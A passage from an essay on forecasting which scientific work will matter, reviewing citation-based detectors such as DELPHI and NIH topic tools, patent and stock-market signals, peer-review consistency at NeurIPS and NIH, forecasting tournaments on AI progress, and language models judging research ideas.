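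### Finding breakthroughs from early citations

Several groups have tried to predict a paper's importance from how scientists first react to it. Winnink (2017), in *Early-stage detection of breakthrough-class scientific research*, started with four recognised breakthroughs: the isolation of graphene, a type of HIV drug, the system cells use to mark proteins for destruction, and the discovery that genes contain non-coding stretches. He turned patterns in their early citations into five rules.

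One rule selects papers that draw in many new researchers. The number of different first authors who have cited the paper must rise by at least 52 between the end of its first year and the end of its third, because that was the increase for the graphene paper. Another rule selects papers cited by a growing number of disciplines. A third selects papers with nearly the opposite pattern, in which at least 90% of the citations come from the discoverers' own circle, as happened with the work on marking proteins.

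In *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan tried the five rules on 2,715,651 articles and letters from 1990 to 1994. They first kept only the 10% of papers in each discipline that had the most citations after two years. The rules flagged 4,946 papers under one way of dividing science into disciplines and 15,074 under another. Eight Nobel Prizes rested on work from those years, and the rules flagged at least one founding paper for five of them. That is a hit rate of 63%, but with only eight prizes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

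If only Nobel-winning work counted as a success, precision would be about five in 15,000, or 0.03%. Picking papers at random would give about three in a million, so the rules did roughly a hundred times better than chance. This standard is too harsh, since many important papers never lead to a prize. The rules also flagged all eleven eligible papers on *Nature*'s list of the hundred most cited ever, but this is less impressive because the rules use early citations to predict later ones.

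Winnink and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores sleeping beauties (papers that go largely unnoticed for years before attracting attention), and that they did not test how often a paper looks like a breakthrough early on and then fails. They give cold fusion as an example of such a failure. When chemists and physicists everywhere rush to check a claim, it is likely to bring in many new authors from many disciplines, whether or not it is true.

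In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (2021), James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT described DELPHI, a machine-learning system that they applied to papers from 42 life-science journals. According to Chemistry World, they trained it on more than 1.6 million papers from 1982 to 2019, using 29 features of each. These included citations, the journal's standing, and changes over time in the authors' h-indices, which measure output and citations.

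DELPHI predicts whether a paper will be in the top 5% for "time-scaled node centrality" five years after publication. This measures how well connected the paper is within a network of papers, authors and institutions, adjusted for its age. *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* (MIT News) reports that DELPHI found more than twice as many of these papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would miss. It identified some within a year of publication.

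Weis and Jacobson also tested DELPHI on twenty papers behind important biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. MIT News says it found all of them, but Chemistry World says it found 19. Weis told Chemistry World that the system missed a method for studying how chromosomes fold, partly because many of the papers citing it appeared in journals outside the database. This is a problem for any system that covers one field, because sleeping beauties often begin to attract citations in another.

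Finding 19 of 20 is a hit rate of 95%, but a list made up of successes can't be used to calculate precision, the share of flagged papers that are founding papers. Suppose that DELPHI flags 5% of all papers and that one paper in 10,000 founds a technology. Even at that hit rate, only about 0.2% of the flagged papers would be founding papers. Flagging might help a funder choose papers to read, but it wouldn't be precise enough to decide which work to fund.

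Weis and Jacobson provided a fairer test in 2021 by publishing a list of 50 papers from 2018 that they predicted would have a high impact by 2023, before anyone could know the outcome. Two or three out of fifty papers picked at random should reach the top 5%, so even twenty would be impressive. However, publicity for the list may have brought the papers some extra citations, and the papers already had about three years of history when Weis and Jacobson made their predictions.

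Critics objected mainly to what DELPHI was predicting. Andreas Bender, a chemist at Cambridge, said it would perpetuate existing academic biases. Daniel Koch, a biophysicist at King's College London, complained that a system that defines impact by citations optimises "scientific self-reference". Lutz Bornmann, who studies how to measure research impact, called the first results promising but wanted much more testing. Weis described DELPHI as an addition to human judgement and said he did not expect it to find every founding technology early.

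Koch's objection seems right for anyone trying to foresee a technology. Many of DELPHI's features measure how well known the authors and journals already are, and it uses them to predict how well known the paper will become. A system could do this accurately without detecting whether the invention will work.

### Forecasting whole topics

The growth of a topic with hundreds of papers is easier to predict than the citations of a single paper, which can depend on one influential reader. In the early 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) to exploit this. Its teams wrote software that analysed scientific papers and patents in several languages to find emerging technical fields. The agency wanted continuous coverage of all fields, which no group of human analysts could provide.

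Dewey Murdick, who had managed FUSE, published a forecasting method with Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack in 2020. It sorts papers into small research communities by their citations and predicts which communities will grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. They checked hundreds of thousands of its forecasts against what happened. The method beat the accuracy benchmarks set for FUSE in six of nine major fields of science, and in ten of the eleven disciplines within computing.

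These are better tests than a list of twenty famous papers because they include communities that did not grow, so they can reveal false alarms. But they count a forecast as successful if researchers went on to publish many more papers on the topic, which can also happen when the topic is a dead end. Three years is also a short lead time. In early 1939, most physicists could have correctly forecast that physicists would soon write much more about fission.

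Biomedicine has a more practical measure of success: whether a finding reached patients. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) used data from the first two years after a paper's publication to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite it. They report an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56.

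The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that no paper would get a clinical citation would have been right 74% to 90% of the time. This range assumes that the accuracy and F1 score come from the same papers. If so, out of every 1,000 papers the system correctly flagged about 100 and made about 160 mistakes, counting false alarms and misses together, which means that between 100 and 260 got a clinical citation. The F1 score is more informative, and 0.56 is respectable for a prediction based on two years of data. But clinical citations are far more common than signal reports, and a paper can get one without leading to a treatment.

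Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have since moved from analysing individual papers to analysing topics. They sorted about 18 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics and studied how scientists had responded to past breakthroughs, as one of them explains in Good Science Project's *Making Our Own Luck*. The method relies on co-citation, in which a later paper cites two earlier ones together. *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern in these links that appears up to twelve years before a breakthrough.

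Twelve years would be a very useful lead time, but it is a maximum, and the method's value depends on how often the pattern appears without a breakthrough following. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 topics are heading for a breakthrough, and the method flags all of them along with 1% of the rest. It would flag about 550 topics, of which about 9% would be heading for a breakthrough. Similar assumptions give a much lower share for single papers, because breakthroughs are rarer among papers than among topics. A funder could reasonably give each topic on such a list a little more money.

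NIH says its tool now scans more than 35 million publications for topics likely to produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years. The examples in NIH's *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs* include CAR-T therapy, which uses altered immune cells, and research on breast cancers with low levels of the protein HER2, where the number of papers rose steadily from 2018. Both were chosen after they had succeeded, so they have the same weakness as Patel's three documents. New forecasts will take a long time to check, since one made at the end of 2025 could still come true in 2037. NIH is also a major funder, so if it spends more on the topics it flags, it may help make its predictions come true.

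Some of these early signals would not be news to specialists. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* finds signs of future drugs thirteen or more years before approval, often before mid-stage clinical trials begin. The signs include the sudden growth of a research topic, a large number of review articles and many citations from clinical papers. Researchers in a field already know about a topic that has dozens of reviews, so the lead over well-informed researchers must be much shorter than thirteen years.

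*Forecasting high-impact research topics* (2024) builds a network of scientific ideas from more than 21 million papers and uses it to predict which new research directions will have the most impact, again measured by citations.

| Method | What counted as success | Timing | Main result | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnink and colleagues | Work that led to a Nobel Prize | 2–3 years after publication | 5 of 8 prizes | On past papers |
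| DELPHI | Top 5% for centrality after five years | Sometimes within a year of publication | 19 of 20 on a list of important papers | On past papers, plus 50 forecasts for 2023 |
| Klavans, Boyack and Murdick | Exceptional growth of a topic | 3 years ahead | Beat the FUSE benchmarks in 6 of 9 fields | On past years |
| Hutchins and colleagues | Citation by a clinical trial or guideline | 2 years after publication | F1 of 0.56 | On past papers |
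| Davis and colleagues | A biomedical breakthrough | Up to 12 years ahead | A pattern in co-citations | On past breakthroughs |

### Patents that cite neglected papers

An inventor may find a use for a paper before other scientists take an interest in it, so a patent citation to a neglected paper might be an early sign that the paper matters. In *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, Van Raan examined 1,021 sleeping beauties from physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science. Patents had cited about a quarter of them, compared with about 4% of all papers.

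That comparison is biased in favour of the sleeping beauties. Each eventually received at least 50 citations from other papers, while many ordinary papers never receive any, so one would expect patents to cite the sleeping beauties more often anyway.

In *Patent citations to scientific papers as early signs for predicting delayed recognition*, Du, Li and colleagues (2019) used a modified beauty coefficient to rank about 20,000 papers from *Science* and *Nature*, all with at least 200 citations, by how delayed their recognition was. They compared the 200 papers with the most delayed recognition to the 200 that had become famous fastest and faded. Patents had cited 49.5% of the delayed papers and 35% of the others. Among the papers that patents did cite, the delayed ones were each cited by about 40 inventions and the others by about eight.

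For 69 of the 99 delayed papers that patents cited, the first patent citation came before the burst of scientific citations. Across all 99, it came 6.7 years before the burst on average, with a range from 29 years before to 19 years after. Du and colleagues also found that the gap was shorter for more recent papers. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because a paper from the early 1990s could enter the study only if its burst had come by 2015, which rules out the longest gaps.

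Someone watching for patent citations would have found 69 of the 200 delayed papers (35%) before they woke. We can't tell from Du's study what share of the neglected papers cited in patents later wake, because every paper in it became highly cited. As a rough guide, suppose that one neglected paper in a thousand is a sleeping beauty, and that patents cite 35% of these and 4% of the rest. About 0.9% of the neglected papers cited in patents would then be sleeping beauties. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because patents are likely to cite fewer than 4% of neglected papers. A patent citation is therefore a good reason to read an obscure paper, even though the paper will probably never become highly cited.

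### Stock prices and the value of patents

Investors have a stronger incentive than scientists to judge an invention correctly, and they judge it at once. In 2017 the economists Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman used investors' reactions to estimate the value of US patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. They measured how a company's share price moved in the few days after the patent office announced a grant.

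Share prices move for many reasons, so the economists attributed only a small part of each movement to the patent. They also adjusted for investors already expecting many applications to succeed. Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and the economists attribute a 0.02% rise, or $4 million, to a patent. If investors had thought a grant 56% likely, the share price already included 56% of the patent's value, so the $4 million is the remaining 44% and the full value is about $9 million. If the company received three patents that day, the economists would divide the value equally among them.

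Patents with higher stock-market estimates of their value tended to receive more citations later, which suggests that investors knew something about their importance. These estimates are one of the few numerical measures of how patents were judged at the time, without hindsight, and they are available years before citations accumulate.

But the stock-market method is poorly suited to finding one remarkable patent. A large company may receive dozens of patents on the same day, and the method gives them all the same value, whether brilliant or trivial. It measures what a patent is worth to its owner, which can be little even if the technology transforms society. It works only for companies with traded shares, so it can't value patents owned by the University of Pennsylvania, where Karikó did her work on RNA. Since late 2000 the US patent office has also published most applications 18 months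 after filing, so investors may have reacted to a patent long before it is granted.

Papanikolaou and Seru also worked with Bryan Kelly and Matt Taddy on a measure that covers patents of every kind. In 2021 they compared the wording of about nine million US patents going back to 1840. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that later inventors built on it. The method can identify important nineteenth-century patents, which were granted long before US patents routinely listed citations.

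Kelly's measure probably identifies influential inventions better than a few days of share prices do, but nobody can calculate it when a patent appears, because it requires comparison with later patents. Until those exist, the measure can't distinguish an original invention from an original mistake. It is most useful for checking other methods, for example by testing whether the patents that investors valued most at the time were also the ones whose wording later inventors took up.

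### Attention, technology and missing documents

All the citation methods measure researchers' attention, which the earlier cases show can differ greatly from technological importance. A rule based on early attention would probably have flagged cold fusion, LK-99 and the ceramic superconductors, and missed Kao's fibre proposal and Karikó's RNA paper. Winnink's rule about citations from the discoverers' own circle suits the RNA paper better, because Karikó's group did most of the early follow-up. But it could have flagged the paper only if the paper had first reached the top tenth of its field.

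Citations arrive too late to help when researchers recognise a discovery quickly. Physicists recognised the importance of fission within days, before anyone could have published a paper citing Hahn and Strassmann. Citation methods are most likely to be useful when a few specialists have seen that a discovery matters but the news has not yet reached funders or other fields.

Newer tools try to measure effects outside science. *Will your study change the world?* (Owens) describes Funding the Frontier, which links research papers to patents, policy documents and clinical trials. *Can AI Predict the Commercial Value of the Next Scientific Breakthrough?* (Fuqua School of Business) describes a Duke University tool that estimates a discovery's commercial potential before it has any citations or patents. These outcomes are closer to what a reader of signal reports wants to know about, though a patent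 or policy document may still have no practical effect.

No such tool can rank a document that isn't in its database. That rules out private pamphlets like Silliman's and secret documents like Szilard's patent and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Of the three documents Patel had in mind, a citation database could have covered only Kaplan's paper from the start.

Secrecy can also make the public record misleading. Breit's committee was holding back papers, so by 1942 a program that used American journals to forecast the growth of research topics would have indicated that physicists were losing interest in fission, just as the United States was starting the Manhattan Project.

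## How well reviewers, forecasters and language models pick out important work

Citations take years to build up, but editors and funders have to judge work when it reaches them. Researchers have compared many of these decisions with what happened later, and have scored the predictions of forecasters and language models the same way.

### Editors and reviewers

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* or *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. These journals accepted 62 of them, and other journals later published 757 of the rest, according to a news article in *Nature*.

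On the whole the editors and reviewers chose well, and manuscripts with better reviews tended to attract more citations. But the three journals rejected all 14 manuscripts that later became the most cited. Editors turned down 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

The journals accepted none of the 14, but they accepted only about 8% of all the manuscripts that were eventually published. If they had picked 62 of those at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. So the result doesn't show that editors were prejudiced against the best work, though it does suggest that their skill with ordinary manuscripts helped them little with the very best ones. If each of the 14 had had a 20% chance of acceptance, the journals would have missed them all only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴).

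In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, a reply on the *BMJ*'s website, Bloom (2014) objected that editors don't select papers for their future citations. That's fair, since a clinical journal might prefer a trial that helps doctors to a paper that many researchers will cite. But the *BMJ*'s editors also did badly when researchers asked them directly to predict citations. Nine of the ten editors put no more than half of the manuscripts in the right citation category. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the ten editors scored between 0.02 and 0.27.

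Reviewers in economics seem to do somewhat better. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals. Economists often post drafts before publication, so the two could also count citations to rejected papers. Papers that reviewers recommended more strongly were more likely to be among the 2% most cited, though that is still a far larger group than signal reports.

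### Grant scores

NIH asks committees of scientists to score research proposals, and mostly funds them in order of score. It converts the scores to percentiles, with 0 as the best. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the percentiles of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Grants with percentiles one standard deviation worse (about ten points) led on average to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

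Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and allowed for each applicant's earlier papers, grants and institution. The relationship between scores and later results remained, so reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half only about 54% of the time.

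Part of the disagreement comes from leaving out about 34,000 grants with worse scores. Narrowing the range of scores weakens almost any correlation, just as height predicts basketball ability less well among professional players than among people in general. But the narrower range is the right one for a funder who has already rejected the weak proposals.

The two results are also more consistent than they seem. The average grant in Li and Agha's study led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop from that average is about 43 citations, or 0.075 of a standard deviation. That effect would account for roughly 0.6% of the variation (0.075²), which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. Reviewers' scores can therefore be informative on average across a hundred thousand grants but provide almost no help in choosing between two of them.

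The scores were most informative at the top, which is the most encouraging result for anyone looking for exceptional work. The best-scored grants, those near percentile 0, produced about five more papers in the most cited 0.1% per hundred grants than those near the 10th percentile. The average across all grants was about five such papers per hundred. Fang and colleagues also found significantly more citations for grants with percentiles of 2 or better. The extra papers would be a worthwhile gain for NIH, but no one could tell from the scores which grants would produce them. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

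Neither study can show how many important proposals NIH rejected, because both covered only funded grants. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's study had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH staff had presumably made exceptions to fund them. These grants did better than their scores suggested, which is slight evidence that the staff spotted something the committees had missed.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

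Reviewers can't reliably pick out important work if they don't agree on which work is good. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence tested whether reviewers agree in 2014, when they chaired the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees review each one. Of these, 166 went through the whole process. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

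| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rate would have disagreed on about 36%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. So few papers were accepted that the true overlap could be anywhere from about 38% to just over 60%.

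The organisers weren't surprised. Before seeing the results, Cortes had guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, and Lawrence had guessed 20%. The median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%.

The conference grew enormously over the next few years, but its reviewing stayed about as consistent. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 and reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if a different committee had reviewed the submissions. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers that year, and its simulation of three-reviewer committees produced a similar figure.

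Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts to find out where the disagreement came from: a part common to everyone who read the paper, the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of generosity or harshness, the common part and the personal part varied by almost the same amount (1.28 and 1.27).

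This model probably makes the committees look more reliable than they were. It implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers. Averaging three reviewers' scores cancels out some of their personal opinions, so the average scores of two committees should correlate at about 0.75 (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3)). The actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other when they discussed the papers, in which case averaging their scores would cancel out less of their personal opinions.

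Cortes and Lawrence also counted how often other researchers had cited the papers. A correlation of 0 would mean that a score was no guide to citations, and 1 would mean it was a perfect guide.

| Reviewers' judgement | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Likely to have a major impact (yes or no) | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence in the review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
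| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

The first figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The narrower range of quality among accepted papers may explain some of the difference, as with the NIH grants. But one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, so rejection did not prove that a paper would be unimportant.

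The best predictor of a paper's citations was how confident its reviewers felt, regardless of their opinion of the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts more citations. But confidence explains only about 6% of the variation in citations (the square of a 0.25 correlation).

Greater agreement would not necessarily improve decisions, since two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Cortes and Lawrence point out that inconsistent mistakes may be preferable to consistent ones, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. Authors can also resubmit. If each committee independently had a 50% chance of accepting a paper, three in a row would reject it only one time in eight. Resubmitting would not help if the paper went to someone who applied the same mistaken rule each time.

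### How reviewers treat novelty

Signal reports may suffer because reviewers share the mistake of marking down unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for this mistake in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from the school and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, making 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

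Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so distance from the field must have caused the difference. The researchers think experts notice more faults. This fits the reception of Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, when the physicists who knew most about nuclei correctly objected to the mechanisms he proposed.

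The choice of reviewer made a large difference. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest experts' scores, a typical proposal moved by about 32 places.

Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by looking for pairs of medical keywords in a proposal that no earlier publication had combined. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. A drop of that size would matter mainly to proposals close to the cut-off.

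The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the topic, the applicant's record and features of the text, which they could do for only 689 pairs. The estimated penalty across the full range of novelty was 2.67 points with these adjustments, but only 0.25 without them, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals. That is plausible, but the result depends so heavily on the adjustments that it needs repeating.

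They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. If most of them fail, marking them down is sensible for a funder who wants each grant to produce something, but a bad policy for one who is willing to fund many failures to find a rare great success.

### What the authors themselves foresaw

Even authors often don't see the importance of their own work at the start. For *Transformative Research Is Not Easily Predicted*, Gravem, Bachhuber and colleagues contacted 110 ecologists whose papers had at least 650 citations or appeared on a list of influential papers. They asked the ecologists at what stage the potential of their research to transform the field had become clear, and 72 replied.

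Only four of the 72 ecologists chose the proposal stage. Twenty chose data collection or analysis, and 34 chose writing, publication or later. Asked separately, 61% said they had not anticipated their contribution when they wrote the proposal, and 23% said they had.

Interviews with six other ecologists give some idea of how this happens. William Ripple went to Yellowstone to find out why young aspens were no longer growing there. He thought of wolves only after seeing a visitor-centre photograph of a wolf standing among aspens. Wolves eat the elk that eat the trees, and his paper with Eric Larsen on this chain of effects started a large field of research.

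Hindsight bias should make successful scientists exaggerate what they foresaw, so their denials of foresight are fairly convincing, although some scientists may have been modest. The survey left out ecologists who confidently expected to transform their field and failed, so it can't show how often an author's confidence is justified.

A proposal also contains much less information than a finished report. Only 14 of the 72 ecologists said they recognised their work's importance after publication. Many of the others therefore knew before any outside reader could have read the paper. This is one reason to take an author's view seriously once the results are known.

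### Forecasters and AI progress

Forecasters state probabilities before the outcome is known, so hindsight can't affect their forecasts. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He described the results in *AI forecasting two years in*. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects up to postgraduate level.

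For the first year, the forecasters predicted scores of about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were about 50% and 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Steinhardt said that he and the other experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress.

The contest website limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which made the forecasters look more overconfident than they were. But one forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, thought the MATH score would very probably have been above their 95th percentile even without this limit.

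These forecasters had little published evidence for predicting MATH scores. According to the same discussion, the only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and were obtained before the technique of having a model write out its reasoning was in use. Kaplan's scaling laws had been public for more than a year, but they gave no way to predict a score on mathematics problems.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

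| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters had more evidence to work from than Steinhardt's. By the time the tournament began in June 2022, GPT-3 was two years old and researchers had published several larger models. The participants still underestimated progress, although the experts were closer.

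The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. A reader who had learned from the AI questions to always expect faster change than forecasters predict would have overestimated hydrogen's progress.

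Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

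Forecasters who did well on questions about the next three years also did not lean towards any particular view of the risks up to 2100. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find good judges of signal reports by their forecasting records, because those records usually cover two or three years and the importance of Karikó's RNA paper took fifteen to become clear. One of the tournament's longer-term questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

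Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. The institute later set up a continuing panel of experts, and in 2026 it said that recent benchmark results were well ahead of the median expert's expectations. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of task horizons for 2026 looked too low by March. She reviewed ten of her other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. Her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year sounded precise but was hard to score. By summer she thought it had clearly failed, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous.

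### Language models as judges

Language models can read far more reports than any person, so they are the obvious candidates for searching a large collection. But a model's training text may describe what happened after a report appeared, a problem researchers call leakage. A current model given Silliman's report has already been trained on text about the oil industry, and telling it to ignore what happened later is unlikely to work any better than it did with Fischhoff's students.

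The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), draws such questions from a bank that its organisers keep updating. In the first round of 1,000 questions, the best models did only about as well as the median forecast of the general public. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models from 2023 often did little better than guessing and were often overconfident.

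Models have improved quickly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its conclusion in the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines ten analyses by Metaculus with other work, finds that models are better than the public and competitive with active forecasters, but still worse than the best forecasters. Both test general forecasting, so a good result doesn't show that a model can judge research.

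*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) comes closer to judging research. Its researchers described two ideas with the same goal to a model, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and let it search for related papers. To make it less likely that the model had already seen the results, they tested it on pairs from papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

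The trained system chose correctly 77% of the time. On 45 difficult pairs about language processing, it got 29 right (64%), while groups of five human experts got 22 right (49%). Each group spent more than 45 minutes in total on a pair.

The test had only 45 pairs, so the system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%, and it may be only slightly better than the experts. The experts did no better than chance, which fits the evidence from peer review. Models without the special training also did no better than chance, although they dated from mid-2025 and current models may be much better.

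The system was about 64% accurate on unpublished ideas. Published papers usually compare a new method with an older one, and researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse. A system could therefore score well on published pairs partly by learning to recognise the newer idea. The researchers tested for several such shortcuts and found that the system did not rely on them, but its accuracy on unpublished ideas is still the better guide to how useful it could be to a funder.

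Researchers later tried the same task with much smaller models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training models with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. Leaderboards make it easy to collect many examples with objective answers. But those answers depend only on benchmark scores, and a method can score higher than its rivals without anyone finding a use for it.

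Models have also predicted experimental results outside AI. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues showed models and 171 neuroscientists two versions of a recent paper's summary, one with the main result altered. On average, the models picked the real version 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the summaries and found none. This is good evidence that models can use the existing literature to tell which result is more likely. That ability may be less helpful for a result like Hahn and Strassmann's, which contradicted that literature.

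Predictions of a new paper's impact are harder to test fairly. Penghai Zhao and colleagues trained models to predict, from the title and abstract alone, how heavily cited a paper would be for its field. A fair test requires papers published after the model's training data ends, and researchers must then wait years for the citations. By that time the model is obsolete. Using older papers avoids the wait, but the model's training data may include information about their success.

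### Four tasks and how they differ from recognition

These studies tested four different tasks, and someone can be good at any of them without being able to recognise a signal report.

| Task | Example | Result | How recognising a signal report differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating quality | NeurIPS committees | Each rejected about half of what the other accepted | Careful work can lead nowhere, and Szilard's patent mattered despite its errors |
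| Predicting citations | NIH grant reviewers | Scores explained about 1% of the variation | Researchers can write many papers about a dead end |
| Predicting a result | A model comparing two research ideas | 77% correct on published ideas | The result may already be known, and the question is what follows from it |
| Extending a trend | The 2022 forecasting tournament | Individuals did no better than a simple rule | Somebody must first notice which trend matters |

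The 77% also comes from a much easier task, choosing between two ideas when one of them always wins. If 0.01% of reports were signal reports, and a judge classified 77% of them and 77% of ordinary reports correctly, only about one in 3,000 of the reports the judge flagged would be a signal report.

Extending a trend is the task most similar to what a reader of Kaplan's paper had to do, but participants in forecasting contests are given the question. Steinhardt's forecasters were asked about MATH, while a reader in January 2020 had to pick out the scaling laws from everything else published that month.

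A direct test would give judges every report of some kind from a single year, ask them to choose the most important, and later check their choices. The judges would have to read thousands of reports for every signal report, and the results might take fifteen years. A smaller study could measure how much one document changes people's forecasts. A survey on AI progress in 2025 came close to this by accident. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so the organisers could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement.

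Language models might shorten the wait to find out whether judgements of a paper's importance are right, because they can be tested on old papers. For example, someone could train a model only on text from before 1939 and ask it to rank that year's physics papers. The model would not know about the atomic bomb, but it would have far less text to learn from than a current model. It could also rank only the documents that people have kept and digitised, and some of those may have been kept because they turned out to matter.
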